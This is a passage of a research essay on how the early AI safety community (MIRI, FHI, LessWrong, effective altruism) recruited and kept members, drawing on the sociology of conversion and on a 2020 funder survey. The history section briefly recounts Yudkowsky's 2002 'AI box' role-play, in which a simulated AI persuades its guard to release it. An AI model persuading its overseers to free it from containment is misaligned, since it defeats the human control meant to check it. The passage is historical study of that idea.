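# Recruitment, identity and commitment in the early AI safety community

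## Who made up the early AI safety community

The early AI safety community was a loose network of writers, programmers, philosophers and donors who, between about 2000 and 2022, tried to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They met on mailing lists and blogs, and later in a few small institutes in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Their greatest fear was an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. They argued, roughly, that a machine far more capable than people would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, and that makers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. The machine might therefore pursue a slightly wrong goal with enormous skill and use up things people need to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a factory AI that maximises paperclips and ends by turning the Earth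 into them.

### A mailing list and an institute

In March 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then 19, started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. According to the list's information page, *LIST*, members aimed to reach that moment "as fast as possible". A second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), followed in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the project of improving human bodies and minds through technology. In 2002, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky twice played an AI locked in a box and both times talked the person guarding it into letting it out. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early member, describes a scattered group that drifted from the list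 to a chat channel, which was "a lot of fun, but a huge time suck".

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised only over the three years after its founding that such a machine might not share humane values, and the institute then moved most of its research to that problem. The field later named it alignment.

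The institute was funded by donations. It moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the technology investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel seems to have stopped donating to AI safety around 2015. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference on AI and other future technologies.

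The institute was short of people as well as money. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality as a way to attract talent.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and CFAR

The writing on rationality appeared as blog posts long before it became a book. It was first published on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started in November 2006 and the economist Robin Hanson later took over. Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, covered human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. They led to LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009. The network that grew around the two blogs is called the Rationalist community.

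MIRI now describes the essays as part of Yudkowsky's field-building, deliberate work to bring people into a research field and support them there. Together with the 2003 message, this suggests that the Sequences were meant to recruit AI safety researchers as well as teach clear thinking. Yudkowsky had recruits in mind at least three years before the blog began. Most readers presumably still came for the reasoning.

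The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the essays' subject in workshops. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith founded it in 2012, with substantial early support from MIRI. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, an amount equal to more than half of MIRI's budget that year.

### The Oxford institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made what was then the largest gift in Oxford's history. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) puts Martin's support between 2006 and 2012 at £1.3 million. Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, warns that the account is one insider's view, but it is the fullest there is.

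For its first years FHI employed three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, funded by a European Union grant. AI became central to FHI's work by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The AI chapter was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised in public. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic, though many worked on pandemics, population ethics and other subjects.

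### Effective altruism arrives

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its early members mostly cared about malaria nets and deworming. Some also held, or came to hold, the view now called longtermism, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. To them, a threat to the whole future was an obvious thing to work on.

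Some effective altruists were slow to worry about AI risk. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers charity, recalls that the people behind it were sceptical when they encountered the idea in 2009, but grew more worried the more they read. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began talking to the Singularity Institute in February 2011, partly because GiveWell's audience kept showing interest. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the institute in 2012. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

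Large-scale funding came after *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the subject to mainstream researchers, and Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on as research grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year and a total of over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2018 alone, it gave FHI £13.3 million.

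People as well as money moved between the community's organizations. By 2016 Dewey had left FHI and was helping to assess MIRI for Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director until 2015, had joined GiveWell as a research analyst. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it described MIRI as part of the EA community and not part of mainstream academia.

### How many people

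No one kept a register of members, so every headcount has been reconstructed afterwards. Spending estimates are a little more reliable. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI, and at about $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme.

The best figure for the end of the early period is 400 people in 2022, from *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, took the geometric mean of three separate estimates. These varied widely, at 196, 267 and 580 for technical researchers alone, so the figure is quite uncertain. One of the three adapted a count by Stephen McAleese, who has since updated that count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Both sources give 400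 for 2022 partly because they both draw on McAleese's count.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006 to 2010 | 3, plus the director | Salaried researchers at FHI, all subjects | Sandberg |
| 2015 | At most 30 | Researchers on existential risk from AI | A reader's recollection, under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| End of 2016 | 7 at MIRI, 3 to 4 at Google DeepMind | The two largest technical teams | AI Impacts |
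| 2022 | About 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000) | Direct work, three quarters of it technical | Hilton |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | Technical and non-technical work | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

McAleese's model gave about 50 technical researchers for 2015, because it counts each organisation's present staff from the day the organisation opened. A reader who had been around at the time said they would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. If 30 is about right, the number of technical researchers grew roughly tenfold in seven years, and a newcomer before 2015 could plausibly have met everyone in the field.

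### Why the field grew outside universities

Academic funders like a known track record and a clear discipline, and Sandberg says FHI began with neither. Government agencies did not offer much either, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that US federal funders still have limited interest in alignment research. Private donors were willing to fund the work and did not require a department or a degree. That suited MIRI, whose founder had no academic career and whose questions belonged to no existing subfield.

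Most academics were not interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

FHI's history mostly supports the rule, although it is the obvious counterexample. In the early years its researchers had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Later it had plenty of money but could not spend much of it. Staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into a usable account after the funder and the university had already approved it. The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. FHI was partly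 at fault. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and reports that Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

Independence also meant that hardly anyone could tell whether the work was good. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, it used four technical advisers and eight outside academics. They judged the papers technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Open Philanthropy called its verdict uncertain but still gave MIRI a grant. A university department would also have judged the work imperfectly, but a newcomer to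 MIRI had no department to consult and had to rely on colleagues who already believed in the project.

### What a newcomer gave up

Joining the early AI safety community could mean giving up prestige. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes its writer's embarrassment at mentioning the Singularity Institute. The writer began following the institute in 2006 and took its ideas fairly seriously, but the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. In 2016, Open Philanthropy believed that some mainstream AI researchers still avoided the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI. FHI at least had the prestige of being at Oxford.

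There is less evidence on pay. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 in 2016, and noted that moving from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI could raise a researcher's cost roughly tenfold. Those figures include overheads and computing, so the gap in take-home pay was smaller, but it was probably still large for anyone with the skills to work at a technology company.

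Job security was poor everywhere. Martin's first grant to FHI covered a few people for three years, and staff worked on temporary contracts. MIRI depended on each year's donors, and in 2015 it spent $1.65 million and took in slightly less. But FHI researchers didn't have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in journals, and some people would accept a worse contract for that. Before 2015, joining the field was a poor way to gain money or standing.

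### Recruitment, commitment and the word "cult"

Recruitment is how an outsider comes to take part, whether or not anyone set out to recruit them. It includes both Yudkowsky's plan to attract programmers with a book and the path of a student who found LessWrong through a search engine and applied for a job three years later. Commitment is how much of their time, money, career and relationships a person stakes on a group or cause. A philosopher who took a three-year contract at FHI was somewhat committed, and one who also moved in with colleagues and gave away a tenth of the salary was more committed.

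A high-demand group asks for a large share of its members' time, money, loyalty or private life. The term applies whether or not the group does harm. Monasteries, elite military units and start-ups in their first year all qualify.

In ordinary speech, "cult" covers odd beliefs, a revered leader, heavy demands and abuse all together, so a critic who has shown the first two may seem to have shown the last. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) reports that the Harvard chaplain Greg Epstein points to the Rationalists' shared houses, founding texts, conversion experiences and charismatic leaders, and asks how much more cult-like a group has to get. These are real features, but a monastery also has shared living and a founding text, and those don't show whether it mistreats its novices. The word also has no agreed threshold, and it is an insult, which is why most scholars of religion replaced it with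 "new religious movement". It is more useful to ask separately how much a group demands, how hard it is to leave, and whether members come to harm. A few small groups on the community's edges, including the Zizians and Leverage Research, show why those questions need separate answers.

### After 2022

The early period ended fairly sharply in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The collapse also ended a charitable fund that had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in about half a year.

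Governments and companies have since taken over much of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of events and grants up to June 2026, puts the year government funding overtook philanthropy at about 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of the grants it lists. Government bodies account for 24% of the events it records from 2024 onwards and industry for 26%, whereas researchers account for most of the events up to 2013, though the compiler covered recent years in far more detail. AI companies do a growing share of the technical work themselves, on models that outsiders often cannot study closely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, a wider category than the one used in the 2025 count of 1,100 people.

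FHI closed in April 2024 after the faculty declined to renew its remaining contracts. MIRI has largely given up on solving alignment in time and campaigns for a halt to AI development. Newcomers used to struggle to find anyone who took the subject seriously, but now their problem is getting into the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's.

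## What sociology says about who joins demanding movements

Before 2015, people who joined the AI safety community usually gave up some pay, security or standing. Sociologists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, mostly among converts to small religions and volunteers in dangerous political campaigns. According to the entry *Conversion* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, researchers used to assume that converts had suffered some deprivation or trauma and needed religion as a crutch, and some of that thinking later contributed to the disputed idea of brainwashing. Most sociologists now focus more on whom a person knows and what else is happening in their life.

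### Seven conditions for conversion

The most cited model of conversion comes from *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965). They studied a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. They disguised all the names, but the group was the early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. A missionary had brought the message from Korea in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years.

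The researchers observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963. They also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but stayed out. By then they had counted 21 converts and had complete information on 15 of them. From these cases they drew seven conditions for conversion, which they pictured as a funnel. The group hoped to convert all of America, and each condition leaves fewer Americans available to convert.

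The funnel starts with tension, meaning a long and sharply felt gap between the life a person has and the life they want. The causes varied. One man had gone bankrupt over a boarding house, another dreamed of being an inventor and had twice failed at college, and a young mother was unhappy in her marriage. The person must also see problems in religious terms, because people who blame their own minds are more likely to try psychiatry, and those who blame society, politics. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide which explanation he believed. The person must then have been disappointed by ordinary churches and become a seeker, searching prayer groups, occult books and minor sects for a better answer.

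People can live like that for years. The timing of conversion depends on a turning point, when something the person has been doing has ended or is about to end and they have to do something else. Most of the converts were young, so the turning point often involved education. One graduate student had just failed his PhD qualifying exams, and two students in their last year had only vague plans for afterwards.

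At that moment the person has to meet the group and form an affectionate bond with at least one member, unless they already have one. Converts often grew fond of members while they still found the doctrine strange. Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The first American converts were linked by friendship, marriage and work. The missionary befriended a housewife, and she was followed by two friends who lived nearby, one friend's husband, and then his workmate.

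Attachments outside the group must also be weak or out of reach. A newly married student had grown close to the members, but his wife was embarrassed by them. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and his belief took months to fade.

A person who meets all these conditions becomes what the paper calls a verbal convert, someone who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. The remaining condition, intensive interaction, turns a verbal convert into a total convert, who gives time, money and work. Intensive interaction means daily or even hourly contact with people who are already committed, preferably under the same roof. The five early converts professed belief for many months and became total converts only when the missionary moved into one of their homes. This distinction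 is probably the most useful part of the paper for studying the AI safety community, because many people can find an argument about machine intelligence convincing without changing jobs over it.

Lofland and Stark's model fitted all the available data, but that is weaker support than it sounds, because they built the model from the same cases they then used to illustrate it. They describe some people who dropped out partway, but don't say how many people met the model's conditions or how many of those converted. They warned that a model drawn from so few converts to one minor sect might not generalise. They also doubted that the group had any special appeal to the people it won, and thought it had mostly been present at the right time.

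### What survived testing

David Snow spent a year and a half inside Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose American members chant to a sacred scroll and try to get others to do the same. He took part as a nominal convert, and some members did not know he was studying them. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) combines his observations with interviews of 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. Only 330 of the testimonies gave enough detail about the convert's outlook, turning points and manner of recruitment.

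In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies of religious groups, including Hare Krishna and the Mormons. One of the ten was the original study of the Unification Church, so at most nine are independent tests.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu members (Snow and Phillips) | Groups that clearly fit, out of ten (Greil and Rudy) |
|---|---|---|
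| Tension | 69% recalled "spiritual" problems such as a lack of purpose | 7 |
| Religious outlook on problems | 22% | 6 |
| Seeking | 22% | 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event that might count | 5 |
| Bond with a member | 82% came in through a friend or relative | 8 |
| Weak outside attachments | Most kept their ties, and some strengthened them | 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Meetings four evenings a week, plus home visits | 9 |

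The figure for tension supports the model only if converts were more troubled than similar people who never joined. The average member recalled about three separate problems from before joining, but most people have problems. In a 1957 survey of American adults, roughly 75% reported trouble raising their children, 41% reported marital problems and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. The sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement with a matched sample of Catholics who had not, and many in both groups reported high tension.

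There is some evidence, however, that distress may draw people towards some groups. Greil and Rudy point to a study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who measured people's well-being during a Unification Church workshop instead of asking about it years later. Participants scored lower than a matched group of non-members, though a single workshop is weak evidence.

Relying on converts' memories causes a further problem. One Buddhist convert recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" before he joined, and decided only after months of chanting that he had been a "total loser". Other members said they hadn't known they had problems until the practice solved them. Conversion had given these people a new standard for judging their old lives, and they judged them poorly. Snow and Phillips argue that the tension converts report may be a product of conversion rather than a cause of it.

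They make the same argument about turning points. Members mentioned divorces and lost jobs but rarely called them turning points. They reserved the term for moments inside the movement, such as a convention in San Diego where one nurse, already a member for some time, felt real faith. Almost any month of a person's life contains something that will later look like a turning point. The low figures for a religious outlook and for seeking also need some caution, because both came from a single coding category, and Greil and Rudy thought the measures were unlikely to detect an earlier leaning towards the movement's ideas.

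Bonds with members held up better as an explanation for joining, partly because the evidence for them is more reliable. A convert may misremember how unhappy they were in 1968, but they probably remember who took them to their first meeting, and a researcher can often check. Snow could also observe the bonds directly. Of the 15 most active members in his local group, 13 had come in through a spouse, relative, friend or acquaintance. People whom members recruited on the street seemed to stay only if they made friends afterwards. A friend inside explains the movement to the newcomer, makes its claims more believable and adds some pressure to take them seriously.

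The evidence also supported the role of intensive interaction. Each new member had a junior leader, usually their recruiter, who telephoned them, answered their questions, took them on recruiting trips and visited them at home to help with the chanting. Members believed that newcomers drifted away if this contact stopped.

Snow and Phillips conclude that conversion of any kind is highly improbable without close bonds and intensive interaction, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They had no comparison group for bonds, so nobody knows how many friends of members heard the same invitation and did not join. The finding on interaction is also partly true by definition, because a total convert is someone who gives most of their spare time to the group, and such a person would normally meet other members often.

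Recruits to one UFO group are an exception, since they almost never had close ties to members before joining and got little support from them afterwards. Snow and Phillips answer that these recruits were not converts, because they already held the group's general view of the universe and were continuing their search. This is partly convincing, but if joining without friends never counts as conversion, no case can count against the claim that conversion needs friends. The UFO recruits are also relevant here because a programmer who has read science fiction and philosophy for years and then finds an essay about superintelligence is in a similar position.

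### When outside ties have to go

Nichiren Shoshu members had little need to cut themselves off from outsiders. They lived at home, kept their jobs, and were constantly told to look after their friends and colleagues as future recruits. The doctrine also taught them to blame themselves for their quarrels, and some said this had improved their relationships with roommates and parents. The early Unification Church was communal and most outsiders thought it peculiar, so a convert's family was more likely to object, and the convert had more to lose by listening to them.

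Greil and Rudy found that this difference explained much of the variation among their ten groups. Seeking and weak outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public stigmatised and that took over members' lives, such as Hare Krishna. In respectable groups that left jobs and families alone, people could join without either. This makes sense because a member who still has ordinary friends can invite them, whereas a closed group has to wait for people who are already looking. Consistent with this, Galanter found that people who attended a Unification Church workshop and then decided against joining had more outside affiliations than those who joined.

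The ten studies used different definitions and measures, and often gave too little detail for others to check the researchers' judgement. Greil and Rudy eventually concluded that no single sequence describes all conversions and that sociologists should stop looking for one. Lofland had already changed his mind by 1978, when he urged colleagues to study how people "go about converting themselves". A funnel model poorly describes a convert who compares several groups, asks hard questions and negotiates the terms of membership.

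### Friends as recruiters

Two other papers from 1980 made friendship central to the study of recruitment in general. Stark and William Bainbridge looked at the Mormons, who are famous for sending out missionaries. In a passage quoted in *Networks and Religion* (2014), they concluded that ordinary members do most of the recruiting, by making close friends among non-Mormons. Mormon advice to members was to play down religion while the friendship formed and to mention their own only later. In the other paper, Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson argued that successful movements of every kind, political as well as religious, recruit mainly through friends and family.

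Researchers now widely believe that mobilisation happens mainly in personal networks, according to Walgrave and Wouters (2014) in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*. Walgrave and Wouters themselves stress that organisations and the mass media matter too.

Some researchers think the consensus overstates the role of social ties. Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, used data on various new religions to show that friends and family are not always the main source of first contact, and that the usual route in can change as a movement ages. Researchers tend to miss such changes because they study a group at one moment and assume that its members resemble those of other groups. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, argues that New Age and other "marketed" movements mostly attract people who lack a close circle. Such people can learn of a movement through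 a book or an advertised course when they have no friend of a friend to introduce them.

### Freedom Summer

To show that friends influence who joins a movement, a researcher needs to compare people who joined with people who nearly did. Doug McAdam found both groups in the records of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers at the start of the summer.

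His 1986 article, *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, compared 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 accepted applicants who did not. Both groups had filled in the same application forms before anyone knew who would go, so they could not have changed their accounts of their past to fit that decision. This avoided much of the problem with the Buddhist testimonies.

The volunteers belonged to more organisations than the applicants who did not go, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other volunteers. In McAdam's account, strong agreement with a movement's values disposes a person to take part, and experience and supportive friends then help them act on it. Everyone he compared had cared enough to apply, so the comparison best explains that last step and can't show why most American students never applied.

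He also used the term biographical availability, which means freedom from duties that get in the way of activism. His definition, quoted in *Biographical Availability*, includes full-time work, marriage and family duties as constraints that can make taking part harder or riskier. The volunteers were free in this sense. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 22% had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married and 2% were parents.

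Those figures are open to the same objection as the Buddhists' personal problems. Most students in 1964 had no spouse or children whether or not they went to Mississippi, and availability is not among the three factors that set volunteers apart from the people who stayed behind. It may matter earlier, in determining who applies. Beyerlein and Hipp's *A Two-Stage Model for a Two-Stage Process* treats willingness to protest and actually protesting as separate steps for roughly this reason.

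Later evidence on availability is mixed. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) covers Nicaragua Exchange, a campaign in the Central America peace movement of the 1980s. Its findings confirm that personal ties matter but cast doubt on whether availability does. In the sanctuary movement, whose members sheltered Central American refugees in churches, availability did predict how much time people gave. Even so, a full-time job was no obstacle if its hours were flexible or its duties suited the cause. Clergy, for example, had demanding jobs but were among those who gave the most time, because sheltering refugees was close to what they already did.

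### Ties that pull the other way

The Freedom Summer study counted students' friends in the movement but left out the people who might have discouraged them from joining. A student encouraged by friends who were going to Mississippi might also have had a frightened mother or a fiancé urging them to stay home.

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the applicants in 1993 to address this problem. They argued that a tie matters most when it supports an identity the person already values. A Christian student was more likely to go if they saw the project as what a good Christian does, if people in their church agreed, and if nobody else whose opinion mattered to them strongly objected. Past membership of an activist group predicted later activism only when it had left the person with a strong identity that their friends reinforced. *Micromobilization* summarises the research as showing that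 friends matter more for the approval they give or withhold than for the news they pass on.

The newly married student in the Unification Church fits this better than the original model. He had friends in the group and thought its message was probably true, but being a husband mattered more to him. Lofland and Stark would say that his outside attachments were too strong. McAdam and Paulsen would add that his marriage would hold him back only if his wife opposed the group. If she had liked it, the marriage might have led them both to join.

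### Belief after participation

Most of these models start with a person who already leans towards a movement's beliefs. This is often accurate, but few people act on belief alone. In one Dutch study, 74% of the people questioned opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and 4% attended a large demonstration against it. In a related study of a petition, 18% of those who had meant to sign changed their minds within several months. They had been only weakly committed, and few people around them supported the campaign.

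People sometimes take part in a movement before they believe in it. *Micromobilization* reports interviews with 34 women about how they became activists. Friends, partners or relatives had recruited 26 of them, and the other eight had joined on their own initiative. Many attributed their involvement to a change in their beliefs, but for most of them that change came after they had met people in the movement. Some Hare Krishna members likewise committed themselves long before they understood or accepted the theology.

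The best-known work on this is *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008) by the sociologist Ziad Munson, who interviewed Americans active against abortion. Many had been undecided, or had even favoured abortion rights, when a friend or fellow churchgoer first took them to an event. They formed their views on abortion largely by taking part. In Kristin Luker's earlier research, by contrast, anti-abortion activists were more likely than their opponents to have sought out their movement themselves. The findings may differ because they describe different periods, or because some of Luker's activists remembered their convictions as older than they were.

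When members come to believe after they start participating, their reasons for believing may not be the reasons they joined. This does not mean that the belief is false or that anyone has been fooled, since people also learn most of what they know about chemistry after they enrol in a chemistry course.

### Predictions for a movement that recruits through text

The classic studies predate the web, and none covers a movement that recruited mainly through a set of essays, as the early AI safety community came close to doing. A stranger in another country could read Yudkowsky's Sequences without meeting anyone who believed them. The older models still support fairly definite predictions about such a community.

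Most readers who accept the argument will probably do nothing about it. Text reaches many people with little effort, so it should produce many verbal converts and few total ones. The Dutch gap between the 74% who supported a demonstration's aims and the 4% who attended is a rough guide, but changing career demands far more than a day at a demonstration, so the share of convinced readers who do it should be much smaller. A study of residents near Three Mile Island, the site of a nuclear accident in 1979, suggests that text can help by telling sympathisers that an organisation exists. Among people who agreed with the local campaign's aims but took no part, 26% didn't know about the organisation and 8% said that nobody had invited them. An essay can inform the first group, but it is a weak form of invitation for the second.

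If the network models are right, most readers who went on to work in the field should have met someone in the community beforehand, at a meetup, in a chat channel or through a friend who sent them the link. Survey respondents should therefore credit text more often when asked how they first heard of AI risk than when asked what got them seriously involved. If a large share of committed researchers had no personal contact with the community before they applied for a job, that would be evidence against these models.

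It is less clear whether the contact has to be face to face. Lofland and Stark thought that intensive interaction required physical closeness, but in 1965 there was hardly any other way to talk to someone every hour. People can now have daily contact with committed members through a busy mailing list or chat channel. If that is enough, deeply committed members should live almost anywhere. If people need to meet in person, their commitment should deepen after they move to places like Berkeley or Oxford. Finding members clustered in those places would not show that meeting in person mattered, because the jobs were there too.

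Text should also attract people who are already interested in its subject. Someone can join through a friend without that interest, but someone who finds and finishes a long essay on decision theory probably had it already. Early members should therefore resemble the UFO recruits, with years of reading in philosophy, science fiction or transhumanism before they joined. If König is right about marketed movements, many should also have lacked a close circle of people who shared their interests, in which case companionship may have mattered to them as much as the ideas.

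Based on availability, the most likely recruits would be students and recent graduates without children. Availability probably affected how many hours people gave more than whether they agreed with the cause. Programmers with savings and academics who chose their own research topics had some of the freedom that clergy had in the sanctuary movement. Once organisations could pay salaries, a full-time job became the main way to serve the cause instead of competing with it. Salaries would presumably have allowed older people with families to join, but only if the pay was good enough.

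Outside ties should have weakened in some parts of the community and not in others. A software engineer in London who gave a tenth of their salary to charity and read LessWrong in the evenings had no reason to drop old friends. Someone who lived and worked with other members in Berkeley was closer to the communal groups in which Greil and Rudy found weak outside ties. Public opinion should also have mattered, because before 2015 an interest in the Singularity Institute could be embarrassing. Disapproving relatives had more to object to then than they did later, when famous scientists had begun to voice worries about AI publicly.

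How people joined should also have changed over time, as Lewis found in new religions. When a movement has 30 members, hardly anyone knows one, so most recruits have to find it through its writing. Once it has hundreds of members and some student groups, many newcomers will already have a friend in it. The order of belief and participation should have shifted too. Early readers would usually have accepted the argument before they met anyone in the movement, while a student who came to a discussion group with a roommate in 2020 might have started taking part well before making up their mind. Both may now sincerely say that the argument persuaded them. To tell them apart, a survey needs to ask whom they knew in the movement and when they met them, as well as why they joined.

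## What surveys show about how people came in

Open Philanthropy came closest to asking those questions in a survey it ran in the autumn of 2020. The 217 respondents were doing longtermist work or considering it. Many worked on risks from AI or planned to, while others had chosen biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism, and a substantial number were undecided. The results therefore cover a somewhat wider group than the AI safety community.

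### Whom the funder asked

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to suggest people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field forever. The advisers were also meant to suggest people they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours. About 90% filled it in.

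Because the response rate was so high, who was invited matters much more than who declined, and the survey is best read as an account of how people favoured by one funder entered the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, and respondents knew that one of the field's largest funders would see their names beside their answers. The respondents were also an unusually academic group. Open Philanthropy found that 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. 44% had done so as undergraduates, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of effective altruists in general.

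The survey also covers a fairly narrow period. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the overview of the results, Eli Rose estimates that most of the influences people reported date from 2015 to 2018. The advisers were looking for newer people, so the survey mostly left out early members, and the newest recruits had not had time to get noticed. The survey can't show how people joined in the days of the SL4 mailing list, when almost everyone must have arrived through something they read online.

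### First contact

Respondents described how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, most often rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy judged that someone the respondent knew personally played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). The comparable figure for the Buddhists Snow and Phillips studied was 82%.

A stricter count, which required the friend to be central to the story, came out about ten points lower. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, that counted as coming in through the fan fiction. Personal contact was still the most common route on this count. No introducer was named more than twice, so the introductions came through many ordinary friendships rather than a few gifted recruiters.

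Some of the other 64% had gone to a student group's event or taken a philosophy class, and some gave too little detail to classify, but reading alone was a common way in. Four people found 80,000 Hours by searching the web for something like careers that do good, and others started with *Superintelligence* or a post about AI on the blog *Wait But Why*. Thirteen people came across two parts of the network separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and learned only later that the two were connected. The survey did not ask about this, so the true number is probably higher.

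The median year of first contact was 2015. The median age was 20, the mean was about 21, and 27% of those who gave an age were 18 or younger. These ages fit the prediction that recruits would be students without families to support. They also fit the simpler explanation that people of 20 read about careers because they are choosing one.

When Open Philanthropy asked what age would have been best to first hear about the ideas, the median answer was 16. Many respondents wished they had known about them before choosing a degree, and only five wished they had heard of them later. People who have since built a career on an idea are likely to wish they had heard of it sooner, and they may remember their teenage selves as more receptive than they were.

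### How the credit was divided

Besides asking about first contact, Open Philanthropy's survey used four measures of what had influenced respondents most. The first was an open question asking them to think back over their lives since the age of 11 and name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Somewhat under half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or something closely related, and the rest included answers such as "inherent altruism" and "my mom". The second, cruder measure counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in their written answers.

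Respondents then rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. An item earned 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering. Each person could use the strongest ratings only three times. Someone who chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same item contributed the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. An item's score was its share of all the points. Finally, respondents picked the three items that had helped them most.

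Open Philanthropy also calculated weighted versions, which counted people more if its advisers judged their careers more promising. The weighting made a large difference to OpenAI's results, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to rate their employer well.

| Type of influence | Share of credit among the 34 listed items | Share when named individuals are included |
|---|---|---|
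| Organisations | 60–70% | About 40% |
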